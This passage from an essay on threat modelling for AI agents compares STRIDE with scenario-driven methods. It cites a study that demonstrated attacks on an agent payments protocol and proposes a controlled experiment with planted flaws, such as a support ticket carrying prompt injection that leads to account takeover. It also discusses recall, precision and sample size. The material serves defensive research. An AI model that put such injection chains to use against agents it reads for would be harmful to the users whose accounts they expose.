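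Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used MAESTRO to analyse Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They compiled 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one way of deploying the protocol. They then built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. To check their list for gaps, they compared it with the output of STRIDE-GPT, an automated tool that uses a language model to apply STRIDE.

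The demonstrations are a better check than another list because they show that the eight threats are real on at least one system. Comparing two lists shows where they differ but can't reveal a threat missing from both. This comparison is also between a catalogue and an automated tool, not between two groups of people working for the same number of hours.

### What would a fair test look like?

A brief search in October 2026 found no controlled comparison of STRIDE with a scenario-driven method on the same agent. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) shows that such a test is feasible, since researchers have already run and repeated a controlled experiment on versions of STRIDE. Broccia and colleagues tested whether people can read and extend attack trees, but not whether the trees help them find threats, so their experiments leave the main question open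 for agents.

The researchers would first build an agent with known flaws, such as a customer service system like Schneider's. They would confirm each flaw by exploiting it or, for accidents, by making the failure happen. Some flaws should lie in one component, such as an exposed password, while others should require a chain of steps, such as a ticket that leads to someone else's account. A few should need no attacker, such as an agent that books flights for the wrong year. The flaws should not all come from a list supplied by one of the methods, since that method's users would then have the answers.

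Next, they would assign teams at random to a method and give every team the same documents, the same amount of training and the same number of hours. Four groups would be ideal:

- one uses STRIDE on each component
- one applies STRIDE's categories to whole paths
- one traces scenarios through the five zones
- one uses no set method

The second group's results matter most for the dispute about STRIDE. If that group did as well as the scenario group, the benefit would probably come from choosing a path, regardless of which categories the team used afterwards.

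Judges who don't know which method each team used would count the threats the team found, missed and wrongly reported. A chain should count as found only if the team connects the entry point to the harm, for example by explaining that a ticket can take over an account. Just writing "prompt injection" beside the agent that reads tickets should not count. If a team reports a threat the researchers didn't plant, they should test it on the system before calling it false, which avoids the problem Mead described.

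All three counts are necessary. Suppose a system has 20 planted flaws. One team reports 30 threats, of which 12 are real, and another reports 12 threats, of which 9 are real. The first team has better recall (60% against 45%), but the second has better precision (75% against 40%). A bank might prefer the first result, while a small company with one security engineer might prefer the second.

The test would also have to be large, because teams using the same method differ so much. In the Belgian study, the standard deviation of recall was 0.25. If teams in the new test varied as much, the number needed for each method would be roughly:

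n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² ÷ d²

Here d is the true difference in recall between two methods. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 20 percentage points, n is about 25 teams per method. Comparing two methods would then take 50 teams, or about 1,250 hours of work if each team spent as long as the Belgian students did. With five teams per method, a difference of 40 points would at best have slightly more than an even chance of reaching significance, and a difference of 20 points would usually be missed.
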